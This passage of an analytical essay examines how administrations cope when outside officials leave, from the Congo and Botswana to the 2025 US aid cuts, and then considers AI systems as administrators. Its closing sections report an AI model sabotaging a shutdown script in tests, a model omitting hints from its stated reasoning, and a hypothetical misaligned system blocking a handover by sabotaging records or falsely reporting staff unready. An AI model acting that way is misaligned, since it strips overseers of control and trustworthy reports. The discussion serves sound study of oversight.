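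After independence, African governments hired quickly, partly because many guaranteed jobs to graduates, and limited the cost by letting salaries, especially senior ones, fall behind prices. By 1985 the average Tanzanian civil servant's real pay was less than a quarter of its level ten years earlier (IMF 1998). Scholars disagree about whether politicians hired so many people to reward supporters or to absorb graduates (Simson 2016, *Patronage or Meritocracy?*). A country could complete Africanization and then lose its new officials because of low pay, which also made it easy for aid agencies to hire officials in the 1980s and 1990s.

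### Botswana keeps its expatriates

By the usual count, Botswana had 22 university graduates when it became independent from Britain in 1966. Its first president, Seretse Khama, resisted pressure to replace foreign officials before qualified citizens were available. Foreigners continued to hold professional and senior posts, and to do much of the secondary-school teaching, for more than two decades.

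Foreign officials in Botswana held ordinary government posts, usually on fixed-term contracts, and worked for elected ministers who could decline to renew those contracts. Britain topped up the salaries of many of its nationals, so Botswana did not have to pay everyone at the foreign rate. The number of foreigners rose in the 1970s, when diamond money paid for new schools and departments, but their share of the posts fell as localisation continued.

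From 1972 an incomes policy in Botswana required private firms and state companies to keep their pay broadly in line with the government's, which limited competition for the country's few graduates. Botswana was also helped by being at peace, having a small population and, after the first years, being able to fund its own budget. Few fragile states have those advantages, and Botswana's diamond revenue makes it a poor test of whether patience in replacing foreign officials would have worked on its own.

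### A localisation schedule

The numbers in this example are invented. A ministry has 200 senior posts, and foreigners hold all of them. A school-leaver needs four years at university and four in junior jobs to be ready for one. The ministry takes on 40 trainees a year, of whom 30 finish, and 5 percent of local senior officials leave each year. Once the first group is ready,

Local officials next year = local officials this year × 0.95 + 30

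| Years since training began | Local senior officials | Posts that still need foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 200 |
| 8 | 30 | 170 |
| 10 | 86 | 114 |
| 12 | 136 | 64 |
| 14 | 181 | 19 |
| 15 | 202 | 0 |

The programme seems to achieve nothing for seven years, and a donor or minister is most likely to cancel it during that time. If all the foreign officials leave in year 10, the ministry has 114 empty posts even though its training is on schedule.

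Promoting experienced clerks is faster than the university route. If clerks need only two years of preparation and the same number of people are in training, citizens fill more than half the posts by year 5 and all of them by year 9. At the end of 1959, Belgium was planning to transfer power in the Congo in about five years. The university route would have produced no officials in that time, but courses for clerks could have produced many, and some of these courses were already running.

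Retaining local officials matters as much as training them. If 10 percent leave each year, the ministry needs 18 years to fill its posts. At 20 percent it never fills them, because the number of local officials cannot rise above 150 (30 ÷ 0.20), when the 30 who leave each year equal the 30 who join.

The schedule also leaves few openings for later trainees. After year 15 the ministry needs only ten new senior officials a year, a third of the number it trains. Most of those already in the posts are in their late twenties or early thirties, so the next generation may wait decades for promotion.

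### Speed, exclusion and politics

People usually blame the collapse of an administration after independence on a departure that was too fast, on the long exclusion of Africans from senior work, or on politics and war. The cases differ on all three:

| Country | Foreign officials' departure | Nationals in senior posts beforehand | Conflict | Administration in the early years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
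| Congo | Weeks | Almost none | Mutiny, secession, rebellion | Broke down |
| Guinea | Weeks | Some, including ministers | No war | Short of staff but working |
| Mozambique | About two years | Few | War, worst in the 1980s | Shrank, then partly recovered |
| Tanganyika | Several years | Under a third | Brief army mutiny in 1964 | Working |
| Nigeria | Several years | A growing share | Civil war, 1967–70 | Working outside the war zone |
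| Botswana | Decades | Few | None | Grew |

Guinea's state survived the sudden departure of its colonial officials, so such a departure is not enough to explain the Congo's collapse. The comparison does not show which difference mattered, because Guinea had more experienced politicians and also had no mutiny. Botswana similarly weakens the argument that the Congo collapsed because Africans had been excluded from higher education and senior posts. Botswana had only slightly more graduates than the Congo, though about thirty times as many per head, and its administration grew because foreign officials stayed while citizens trained.

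Tanganyika's mutiny is the closest comparison to the Congo's. In January 1964 its soldiers rebelled over pay and over their British officers, much as the Congolese had done. President Julius Nyerere asked for British troops, who ended the mutiny within a week, and he then rebuilt the army. Foreign civil servants did not flee. In the Congo, Belgium sent troops uninvited, and eleven days after independence Katanga's leaders declared the province a separate state, with support from Belgian interests. A mutiny can therefore end without destroying the civil service if the government keeps control of the response.

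In Mozambique, the Portuguese exodus came before the civil war, and for several years the state vaccinated children and opened schools with the staff it had. The worst losses of clinics and teachers came with the war. This suggests that the war did more lasting damage to public services than the exodus did, although farming and trade had suffered badly before the war spread.

In the Congo, the three explanations are hard to separate because each led to the next. Belgium had kept Africans out of the officer corps, their absence set off the mutiny, and the mutiny drove out the Belgian officials, whom few Congolese had yet been trained to replace. Weiss now suspects that the Congolese would have been far better off if Belgium had kept control for a few more years, provided it had rapidly promoted them in the army and the administration. In 1960 he would have condemned this idea as support for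 imperialism. Belgium's record makes such promotion doubtful. Its plan of October 1959 would have kept defence, the economy, foreign policy and money in Belgian hands for a long time, and the Congolese most lacked practice in those fields.

The comparisons also overstate the benefits of slow departures. Foreign officials stay where they are safe, welcome and paid, so a long handover is both a result of stability and a cause of it. None of the countries compared here combined a sudden exit and the almost complete exclusion of Africans from senior posts with lasting peace, so nobody can say how the Congo's ministries would have managed if the army had not mutinied.

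## Handing a function back and testing what local staff can do

The Congo's hospitals had doctors in June 1960, but most had none by September because the Belgians had left. Results achieved while outsiders are present are poor evidence of what will remain after they leave, because they produced part of those results. Suppose a health ministry gets medicines to its clinics on time with help from foreign advisers, donor-paid buyers and a hired trucking firm. The delivery records would look the same whether the ministry's own staff did nine-tenths of the work or one-tenth. The loss after a handover can also be larger than the outsiders' share of the work. If outsiders do only the forecasting but nobody else can do it, the ministry will soon have the wrong medicines, even though it still has trucks and drivers.

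An evaluator has to measure the ministry's contribution separately from the outside administrators', preferably before the handover, while there is still time to fill any gaps.

### Five tests

The easiest test is to count everyone who does the work, including project staff and seconded foreigners, and find what share hold posts on the government's staff list and draw government pay. In Afghanistan's Budget Department, 35 out of 105 did in 2010. But a post on the staff list is secure only while its funding lasts, and in Afghanistan a donors' trust fund was also paying much of the ordinary wage bill.

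So the evaluator also needs the share of running costs, such as wages, fuel and software licences, that the country meets from its own taxes and fees. Grants and loans do not count, even if they pass through the budget. This share can mislead when a donor is leaving, because it may rise while total funding falls. If a donor cuts its contribution from $80 million to $40 million and the government doubles its own from $20 million to $40 million, the domestic share rises from 20 to 50 percent, but the service has a fifth less money.

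An evaluator can estimate the outsiders' share of decisions by drawing fifty recent ones at random, such as orders placed, payments approved and staff transferred, and tracing who proposed and who settled each one. Counting signatures is not enough, because an official may sign whatever his adviser puts in front of him.

Another test is how many of the staff the donor paid or trained still work for the state a year after support ends, including any who have moved to another ministry. The result comes too late to help that office, but a donor working in ten districts could end its support in one a year early and use the result to plan for the other nine.

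The most direct test is to send the outsiders away for a month or more while the work goes on. They take no calls, and nobody uses their passwords. The trial should include something difficult, such as a quarterly drug order, and the evaluator should count the backlog as well as the output, because staff may put off awkward cases until the outsiders return. Where a mistake could kill someone, the outsiders can stay within reach and step in, as long as someone records each time they do. The trial tests the staff's skill and authority, but not whether the work could continue without the donor's money, since the donor usually keeps paying.

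### Two ministries with the same deliveries

Suppose two health ministries each make 1,000 medicine deliveries a month, 950 of them on time. Each has 100 people doing the work, at a cost of $4 million a year. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Ministry A | Ministry B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries on time during the mission | 950 | 950 |
| Posts on the national payroll | 90% | 40% |
| Running costs met from domestic revenue | 70% | 20% |
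| Decisions that outsiders made | 12% | 70% |
| Deliveries on time with the outsiders absent | 860 | 330 |
| Staff still working for the state a year after support ends | 82 | 30 |

A donor that looked only at the first row would treat the two ministries alike. Without the outsiders, A makes 90 fewer on-time deliveries a month and B makes 620 fewer. When the money is also withdrawn, A has to find $1.2 million a year and B $3.2 million. All 60 of B's project staff then lose their jobs, and ten of its 40 government staff leave.

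Averaging the scores would be a mistake. A third ministry that matches A but raises none of its own money would score 90 percent on posts, 0 on money, 88 on decisions that local staff made and 91 on the trial (860 out of 950). Its average would be 67 percent, about twice B's, but it could not pay anyone after the donor left.

The scores also cannot show whether the mission did harm. If B would have managed only 50 deliveries alone when the mission began, the mission built a good deal of capacity, but if B would have managed 600, the mission probably reduced it. Finding out requires running the tests at the start and repeating them every year.

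### America leaves

The American withdrawal of 2025 removed the outsiders and the money together in dozens of countries. According to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*, the government froze foreign aid in January, then dissolved USAID in July and moved its remaining programmes elsewhere. *HIV and the Volatile New World Order* describes an exit without warning, consultation or a chance to plan a phased transition.

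PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, had been paying more than 270,000 clinic workers, mostly community health workers, at a cost of about $600 million a year, or roughly $2,200 each, according to the U.S. State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025). In South Africa, American money had supported over 15,000 HIV posts, and more than 8,000 of these health workers had lost their jobs by March 2025, according to Africa Science News' *Sub-Saharan Africa’s HIV Response After US Aid Cuts*.

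In November 2026 Ipeleng Pusetso Brodie, of the University of South Africa, published *HIV transition justice in Africa*, a review of 30 studies of this withdrawal and earlier ones. Twenty-four used empirical or programme data, four were modelling studies and two were reviews. It found that supplies for HIV treatment could be protected while prevention, testing, outreach, staffing and monitoring shrank.

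Other observed evidence on what happened to services mostly agrees with that pattern. *U.S. Funding Cuts and Health System Challenges in Community-Based HIV Programmes* (Ngubane and Gumede, 2026) found that the cuts disrupted the workforce, information systems and prevention supplies in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. But treatment was also disrupted in some places. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* reports that nearly 2,000 HIV clinics closed worldwide and that PEPFAR-supported treatment of children fell by roughly 15 percent from 2024 to 2025.

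The largest figures are projections. *Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia* models the effects in a country where PEPFAR paid for 84 percent of the HIV programme at the start of 2025. If the disruption never ended, Zambia would have 3.3 million additional infections and 1.6 million additional deaths by 2060. If services had recovered within three months, the figures would be about 55,000 and 33,000. Zambia has since signed a new agreement with Washington, so a permanent disruption now looks less likely.

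Treatment may have held up because Americans went on paying for it, rather than because African governments were better at running treatment than prevention. allAfrica's *What the AIDS Funding Withdrawal Revealed About African Health Law* points out that Washington exempted life-saving HIV treatment from the freeze. The losses may also be larger than they look. Brodie warns that when community organisations close, the people they used to find disappear from routine data. A clinic that stops looking for new patients can still report that it treats nearly all the patients it knows about.

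Countries' own money also affected what they could do next. Ghana had been counting on an average of $154 million a year from USAID, nearly half of it for critical parts of its health system. Semafor reports that Ghana's president released $300 million from a government health fund. In Malawi, where the United States had contributed 13 percent of the national budget, the government borrowed more to make up for lost aid, according to three education researchers writing on allAfrica (2026). The borrowed money would not count toward the test of domestic revenue, although it may have kept services open.

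### Thirty-six health agreements

The State Department wants to replace the old system with agreements between governments, mostly for 2026 to 2030. It had signed 36 by 8 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (2026), which carries the department's press release. Under these agreements, the United States has promised more than $16.1 billion and the other governments $11.1 billion. The count was still 36 on 19 November. That count includes the Philippines, which had no formal agreement in mid-2026, according to the Center for Global Development's *Where the Trump Administration’s Global Health Agreements Stand* (2026).

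The department's case resembles Berg and Ghani's case against technical assistance. Less than 40 percent of American health aid paid for medical supplies and frontline staff. Much of the rest went through NGOs and contractors, 57 of them in Uganda alone, which had reasons to keep their own programmes going. In the 23 largest programmes, recipient governments paid on average only 30 to 40 percent of the cost, a share that had hardly changed in five years. Under the agreements, American funding falls each year, recipient governments' funding rises, and payments depend on meeting targets. Estes (2026), in *Rolling Out the Trump Administration's Global Health Agreements*, says many people welcome the shift towards government systems.

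Several of the promises match the tests. Zambia is to move American-supported health workers into its civil service. Sierra Leone is to put thousands of health workers on its national payroll and take over most of the cost of staff, supplies and laboratories by 2030, according to allAfrica's *Advancing the America First Global Health Strategy*.

The department's figure for money that does not reach the front line includes training, supervision and quality checks, so it is less damning than it sounds. A ministry needs people who can do this work, and cutting the budget for it does not teach anyone to do it. The department cites research that links this spending to worse health results, but donors may send more advisers where things are going badly.

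In *Protecting the Client in US Global Health Agreements* (September 2026), Charles Kenny agrees that governments should provide and pay for their own health services as far as they can. But he argues that the agreements overestimate how much they can do, especially in the short term and in the poorest countries. In many cases, he writes, a government has signed "under financial duress" and cannot credibly promise what the agreement requires. If a government falls short, he wants Washington to keep life-saving services going with money that Congress has already approved.

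The published figures support him for some countries. Think Global Health compared the pledges with forecasts of health spending by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. The pledges of Cameroon, Liberia, Malawi, Nigeria, South Sudan and Uganda exceed the forecasts, while those of Mozambique, Kenya and four others fall slightly short. The cuts are not always smallest where governments are poorest. Compared with 2024, the agreements cut yearly American support by 63 percent in Liberia, 39 percent in Mozambique and 28 percent in better-off Kenya, according to the Center for Global Development.

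Under more than half of the agreements with published yearly figures, combined American and domestic funding would also fall by 2030. The domestic share would rise in these countries, as in the invented example of the $80 million donor, but their health services would have less to spend. It may also be hard to check whether governments keep their pledges. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) notes that it is not always clear whether a pledge means new money or includes existing spending.

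Under the texts the State Department released, a country must meet every target each year to receive its full payment, and missing a spending pledge reduces its American funding. If its currency collapses, the government may lose purchasing power and part of its aid in the same year. Of the texts public by mid-2026, only Nigeria's had a clause that might apply if the United States broke its promises.

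So far the agreements have moved much less money to governments than their purpose suggests. None was operating in mid-2026, and officials acknowledged that few countries would soon receive aid through their own budgets. The State Department has extended its main supply contractor's work until November 2027. Detailed plans were due by 1 October 2026, but nobody had published them by 19 November.

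### Exits with and without notice

Planning alone does not make an exit succeed. *The sustainability of public health programs following donor transition* (Zakumumpa, Ssegujja and colleagues, 2026) compares two American programmes in Uganda that ended with notice, using interviews with nearly 100 officials, health workers and donor staff.

A USAID project to reduce deaths in childbirth ran in western districts from 2012 to 2016. Its staff said from the start that it would last five years. It paid midwives and nurses on the government's own salary scales, so districts could hire many of them when the project ended. District officials said that deaths stayed down in all but one district.

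PEPFAR withdrew gradually from eastern Uganda between 2015 and 2017, after long discussions with national officials. It had paid data clerks, counsellors and supply managers, many in jobs that did not exist in the government's staffing structure. The district managers it employed earned several times as much as their government counterparts, and most looked for new jobs in districts that PEPFAR still supported. Follow-up visits to patients stopped. Officials pointed to a rise in HIV prevalence from 0.64 to 2.2 percent, but the two figures may not be comparable, and prevalence can also rise because treatment keeps people alive.

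One health ministry official thought the government had not replaced PEPFAR's money because it expected PEPFAR to return, which it did in October 2020. An exit date gives a government a reason to prepare only if the government expects the funder to leave and stay away.

An abrupt exit makes it clear that the money has gone, but it leaves no time to create posts or move staff into them. Zambia and Zimbabwe may soon allow a comparison between gradual and abrupt exits. Both had cut new HIV infections by more than three-quarters since 2000, with a great deal of American help. Zambia's support now shrinks over five years, while Zimbabwe lost all of its support, well over $100 million a year, in autumn 2026 after talks failed, according to NPR's *The off-and-on switch for U.S. aid leads to a cliffhanger* (2026).

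The staff and money tests would not reveal one problem with Zambia's gradual transition. Homosexuality is illegal there, and a health worker told NPR that some people stay away from public clinics because they fear arrest. Specially trained NGO staff used to reach them. A trial period should therefore record which patients the service reaches as well as how many.

### Separating parallel systems from lost money

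Critics of parallel systems expect services to collapse when donors leave because the staff and records never belonged to the state. But services also collapse when nobody pays for them, whoever employs the staff. Comparing the two Ugandan programmes cannot separate these explanations, because the maternity districts had both staff and records that belonged more to the state and more funding after the donor left. When the USAID project ended, the World Bank, Belgium, UNICEF and Save the Children all paid for similar work in the maternity districts, while no new donor came to the HIV districts.

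| | New money arrived | No new money arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Many project staff joined the government payroll | Maternity districts | No case in this study |
| Project staff left | No case in this study | HIV districts |

Maternity care and HIV treatment also differ in ways unrelated to the donor. Patients need HIV drugs for life, and Ugandan politicians worry more about voters whose relatives die in childbirth.

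The 2025 freeze could provide some of the missing evidence, because its date had nothing to do with how well each district ran its clinics. Researchers could compare districts in one country where American money had paid government nurses with districts where it had paid an NGO's nurses. If both lost the money in the same week, a difference in what happened next would be better evidence about the parallel system than the Ugandan comparison. Donors may have worked through the government where it was already stronger, so researchers would also need each district's results from the years before the freeze.

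Basic information for such a study is scarce. Think Global Health's *Questions for the America First Global Health Strategy* says there was no known comprehensive assessment, across countries, of what American-supported services could still do. The freeze also cut staff who collected data, so the districts that lost the most may now have the worst records.

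## If the outside administrator is an AI system

Human outsiders eventually leave, or their governments stop paying for them, but an AI system could do some of the same work for as long as somebody kept the service running. There is no well-documented case of an AI system running a whole state function, so the history of human missions offers only an analogy.

### Albania's virtual minister

The best-known attempt to give an AI system such a role is in Albania, which is a candidate for EU membership and not a fragile state. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual minister for public procurement. Rama, who calls Albania a country of cousins where everybody knows somebody, promised tenders free of corruption. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), he said the government was not handing over final decisions.

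Diella is meant to supplement officials, not replace them. *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, a note by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes a system that would help to write tender documents, set price limits and check bidders' papers, with a human expert reviewing its recommendations at each stage. In practice it has done much less. The German broadcaster DW found no evidence that it made decisions, and an IT specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot" on the government's website. A year after the launch, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its specifications were barely drafted, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

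The state IT agency that built Diella, using Microsoft and OpenAI technology, is under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, and prosecutors put its director and her deputy under house arrest. Whatever the courts decide, an AI system with no relatives to favor still depends on people who may favor theirs.

Rama's ambitions have grown all the same. In Paris in November 2026 he spoke of public procurement done entirely with AI, as 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026) reports. A week later he announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with doubts could check the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). But the plan he presented that day uses AI only to analyse risk and prepare documents. Human officials still do the buying, and the outsiders helping them are also human. The UN's project services office has agreed to give Albania's central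 purchasing body six months of technical support, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

Much of what people call AI in government is older, simpler software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) distinguishes five types, from hand-coded systems, which apply rules that programmers wrote, to agentic ones, which carry out tasks with some independence. Governments have used hand-coded systems to administer benefits for years, and even these can do great damage if officials stop checking their results. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, which ran from the mid-2010s to 2019, averaged people's yearly income from tax records to decide whether they had received too much welfare, a check that officials had previously made with employers. The state unlawfully claimed about A$1.7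 billion from some 430,000 people.

### The drain argument without foreign staff

Suppose an AI system takes over the hypothetical payroll office from the first section, which has four remaining clerks and 60,000 wages to pay. The first two steps of the drain argument, better pay outside the state and the departure of skilled officials, mostly do not apply, because the system does not need the clerks and so does not hire them. However, its supplier may recruit the ministry's few good programmers.

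The loss is more likely to come from posts that the ministry never refills. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) cites an estimate of around a billion small transactions a year in British government, such as passport renewals, many of which follow standard rules. Junior officials usually start on this work. As the localisation schedule for African ministries showed, senior officials come from junior posts, so a ministry that stops hiring juniors may not notice a problem for years, until it has nobody to promote.

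The staff formula gives an estimate of the effect of lost learning. If the system does all the work (s = 1) and neither hires anyone away nor trains anyone (p = b = 0), only normal departures change the number of skilled officials, which is multiplied by 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 each year. After ten years, the number falls from 100 to 100 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 60, even with no dismissals.

| Share of the work the AI system does (s) | Extra training (b) | Skilled officials after ten years |
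|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 134 |
| 37.5 percent | 0 | 100 |
| All | 0 | 60 |
| All | 0.05 | 100 |
| All | 0.08 | 134 |

With these invented numbers, the office starts to shrink once the system does more than 37.5 percent of the work. But fully compensating for a system that does all the work takes eight additional trained officials per hundred each year, compared with fourteen for the human mission that did half the work and also hired people away. The AI system could therefore be less harmful, if somebody pays for the training.

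The formula assumes that clerks learn equally well from all work. If the system handled the routine wage payments and passed the difficult ones to the clerks, the clerks might learn more per hour than before. They might also find the difficult payments impossible because they had never handled a routine one.

A contract can require the supplier to keep the payroll register on the ministry's servers, so the records stay in the state. It is harder for the state to keep the method used to decide cases. If the system runs on a supplier's model, the ministry can save every answer but cannot copy the model, and the supplier may replace it with a version that treats the same case differently. A ministry could avoid part of this problem by running an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download it, on its own machines, but that takes money and engineers. In *Technological Development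 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jukni reports that about 95 percent of Albania's public services are online but under a quarter of people there have at least basic digital skills, and warns against depending on a single supplier.

Suppliers are also subject to their home governments. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court. A ministry that relied on a foreign model to run its payroll could face a similar risk of losing service.

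### Signing what the system prepares

Handing the payroll back requires people who can tell a correct payroll from one that only looks correct. The usual safeguard, having a human approve each decision, may not produce such people. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu 2026) argues that officials can still sign off on decisions while the judgement shifts to whatever selects the evidence and drafts the decision. Its model is imperial China, where Tang emperors began using palace eunuchs as messengers after an eighth-century rebellion, to bypass a slow civil service. The eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and in time held more power than his chancellor.

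The same thing can happen through lack of time. Suppose a system prepares 200 bid evaluations a month, and an official needs three hours to check each one properly. Checking them all takes 600 hours, the work of four people. If the ministry keeps only one official, she has 45 minutes for each evaluation and will probably approve most of them because the summaries read well.

Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with stronger, more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Such governments may hide or absorb failures more smoothly, as the theory predicts, or they may have fewer of them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

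*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) uses "capacity dissolution" for the case in which good output continues while people lose the ability to explain, contest or repair it. This differs from ordinary loss of skill, because a ministry could keep two excellent payroll experts and still leave unpaid teachers with nobody who can explain why they weren't paid. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Form without function would look different under an AI administrator, because wages would arrive but the state would be unable to pay them by any other means.

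### Doctors, pupils and programmers

Direct evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes mostly from outside government. The best-known study is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. Four Polish clinics had begun using software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

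If the software caused the fall, three months were enough to weaken well-established skills. But the study was observational, and the clinics did far more of these examinations in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

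Randomised trials of learning give stronger evidence about cause, and their results depend heavily on what the software does. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils practice sessions in mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. Other pupils used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. They did even better in practice, and scored about the same on the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

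Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss in a trial of 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2026. Programmers who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster than those who could not, and they scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

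Other trials found gains in learning. Greg Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in class, and the students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. In Nigeria, a World Bank team found that six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher raised pupils' test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of that gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

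None of these trials involved civil servants or lasted as long as a typical aid project. But they suggest that a payroll clerk who asks for the answer will learn less than one who has to work it out with help, which is also true of a clerk with a human adviser.

### Why a state keeps its officials

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Citizens influence a state visibly through elections, but also less visibly, because a government has to keep enough people educated, content and willing to cooperate for its offices to work.

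They expect AI to weaken this dependence through revenue, force and law. If AI systems produce most of a country's income, the government has less reason to invest in its people or listen to them. If AI systems do the work of police and soldiers, the government no longer needs people who might refuse an order. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may be unable to follow the rules that govern them. Governments would adopt the systems anyway to keep up with rivals, save money and avoid relying on officials who could build power bases of their own. Public services could improve throughout, leaving few people with a reason to object.

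Eubank describes the same mechanism in Somaliland, where rulers shared power because they needed the traders' taxes. With a working AI tax system, the Taliban might not have needed even the trained men they kept in the finance ministry.

Botswana weakens the comparison that Kulveit and colleagues draw with oil states, which can ignore citizens because they do not live on their taxes. It has lived largely on diamonds since the 1970s and has kept holding elections. In a captured ministry, a clerk who can refuse an unjust order can also add a colonel's invented soldiers to the payroll. Replacing the clerk with software removes both possibilities and leaves the decision to whoever controls the software. Their argument also depends on AI doing most of a country's work, and a payroll system alone would do far less than that.

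Wuttke and colleagues tested how people feel about such dependence. They showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some described human officials, some described AI with its benefits, and some added a warning, for example that the state would lose its own expertise and be unable to go back. Hearing only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but it also increased people's sense of losing control. With the warning about dependence, the average score for loss of control was 5.4, compared with 4.1 for human officials, and 82 percent felt a lack of control, compared with 45 percent.

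The experiment measured opinions about imaginary cases, and the people who read the warning had just been told that the state would lose its expertise. It therefore shows that the British public would mind such a loss, but not whether AI causes one. Its most useful finding for an administrator is that the same people can trust a government more and feel less in control of it, so a mission that measured only trust would miss their reduced sense of control.

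### What an AI administrator could do better

An AI system could avoid several problems with human advisers. If a tutoring service cost $20 a month for each official, a year's access for 100 officials would cost $24,000, less than the best-paid Afghan advisers of 2010 earned in four months. The software could also remain available after an adviser on a one-year contract would have left, giving the training time to take effect, and it can explain the same deduction as many times as an official needs.

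Like a human mission, an AI administrator could be much better than nothing. In the earlier example of an office that loses a quarter of its staff each year because of unpaid wages, 100 skilled officials would shrink to about 16 in ten years. A system that got everyone paid on time would leave about 60, even if it did all the work and taught nobody. It would still need a government or a donor to fund the wages.

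An AI system can also log each step it takes, which few human advisers do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) draws on the law governing expert agencies, under which judges who know less than an agency can still require it to act within a limited mandate, consider the evidence and give its true reasons. The paper is about rules for AI itself, but a ministry could set the same requirements for an AI payroll system. The requirement to give true reasons would be the hardest to meet. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used hints that researchers had slipped into questions but mentioned them in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A log of which payments the system changed is good evidence, but the system's explanation of why it changed them is weaker evidence.

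Whether these advantages build capacity depends on what the ministry buys. How teachers and researchers set up the same underlying model determined whether the Turkish pupils learned less. A minister who needs a paper by Friday will want the version that writes it, just as ministers in Juba wanted their advisers to write speeches.

### Failing to hand back, by accident or by design

So far the danger is that the ministry's capacity erodes as an unintended side effect. The system would stop whenever the ministry told it to, but by then nobody could take over its work. A ministry can guard against this by keeping part of the work for its officials, training the rest, and running the office for a month without the system, as in the handover tests for human missions.

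A separate problem is that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its operators did not intend, might act to prevent a handover if staying in charge served those goals. Kulveit and colleagues set this possibility aside, and their argument does not depend on it. There is no known case in public administration, but there is some laboratory evidence that AI models can interfere with being switched off. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of problems to solve and warned it that a script would shut the computer down before it finished. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial, and the model may only have been trying to finish its task. Even so, that tendency could matter in work that has no end point, such as running a payroll.

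Human missions can outstay their purpose too, but several things usually limit them that might not limit an AI system:

| | Human mission | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High enough for donors to review | Possibly too low for anyone to question |
| Pressure from home | Voters and ministers who want the money or the staff back | A supplier that earns more the longer it stays |
| End date | A mandate or contract that someone must renew | A subscription that may renew itself |
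| Staff | Tire, quarrel, fall ill and go home | None |
| Removal by the host | Refuse a visa, as Solomon Islands did to its police commissioner | Switch it off, if somebody else can do the work |

The AI system can compare favourably in the last row, because a ministry that controls its own server can stop a program in a minute, which is much easier than expelling a mission. That advantage lasts only as long as the ministry could still pay its teachers the next month without the program.

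Tests designed to detect accidental erosion of capacity would be less reliable if the AI system were misaligned. It could keep records that are hard for people to use, so that the trial month goes badly, or falsely report that the clerks are not ready. A human contractor could do the same, but with an AI system the independent judge should also not be another copy of the same model. The ministry would need sole authority over the bank account, in addition to the backups and practised clerks that any installed system requires.
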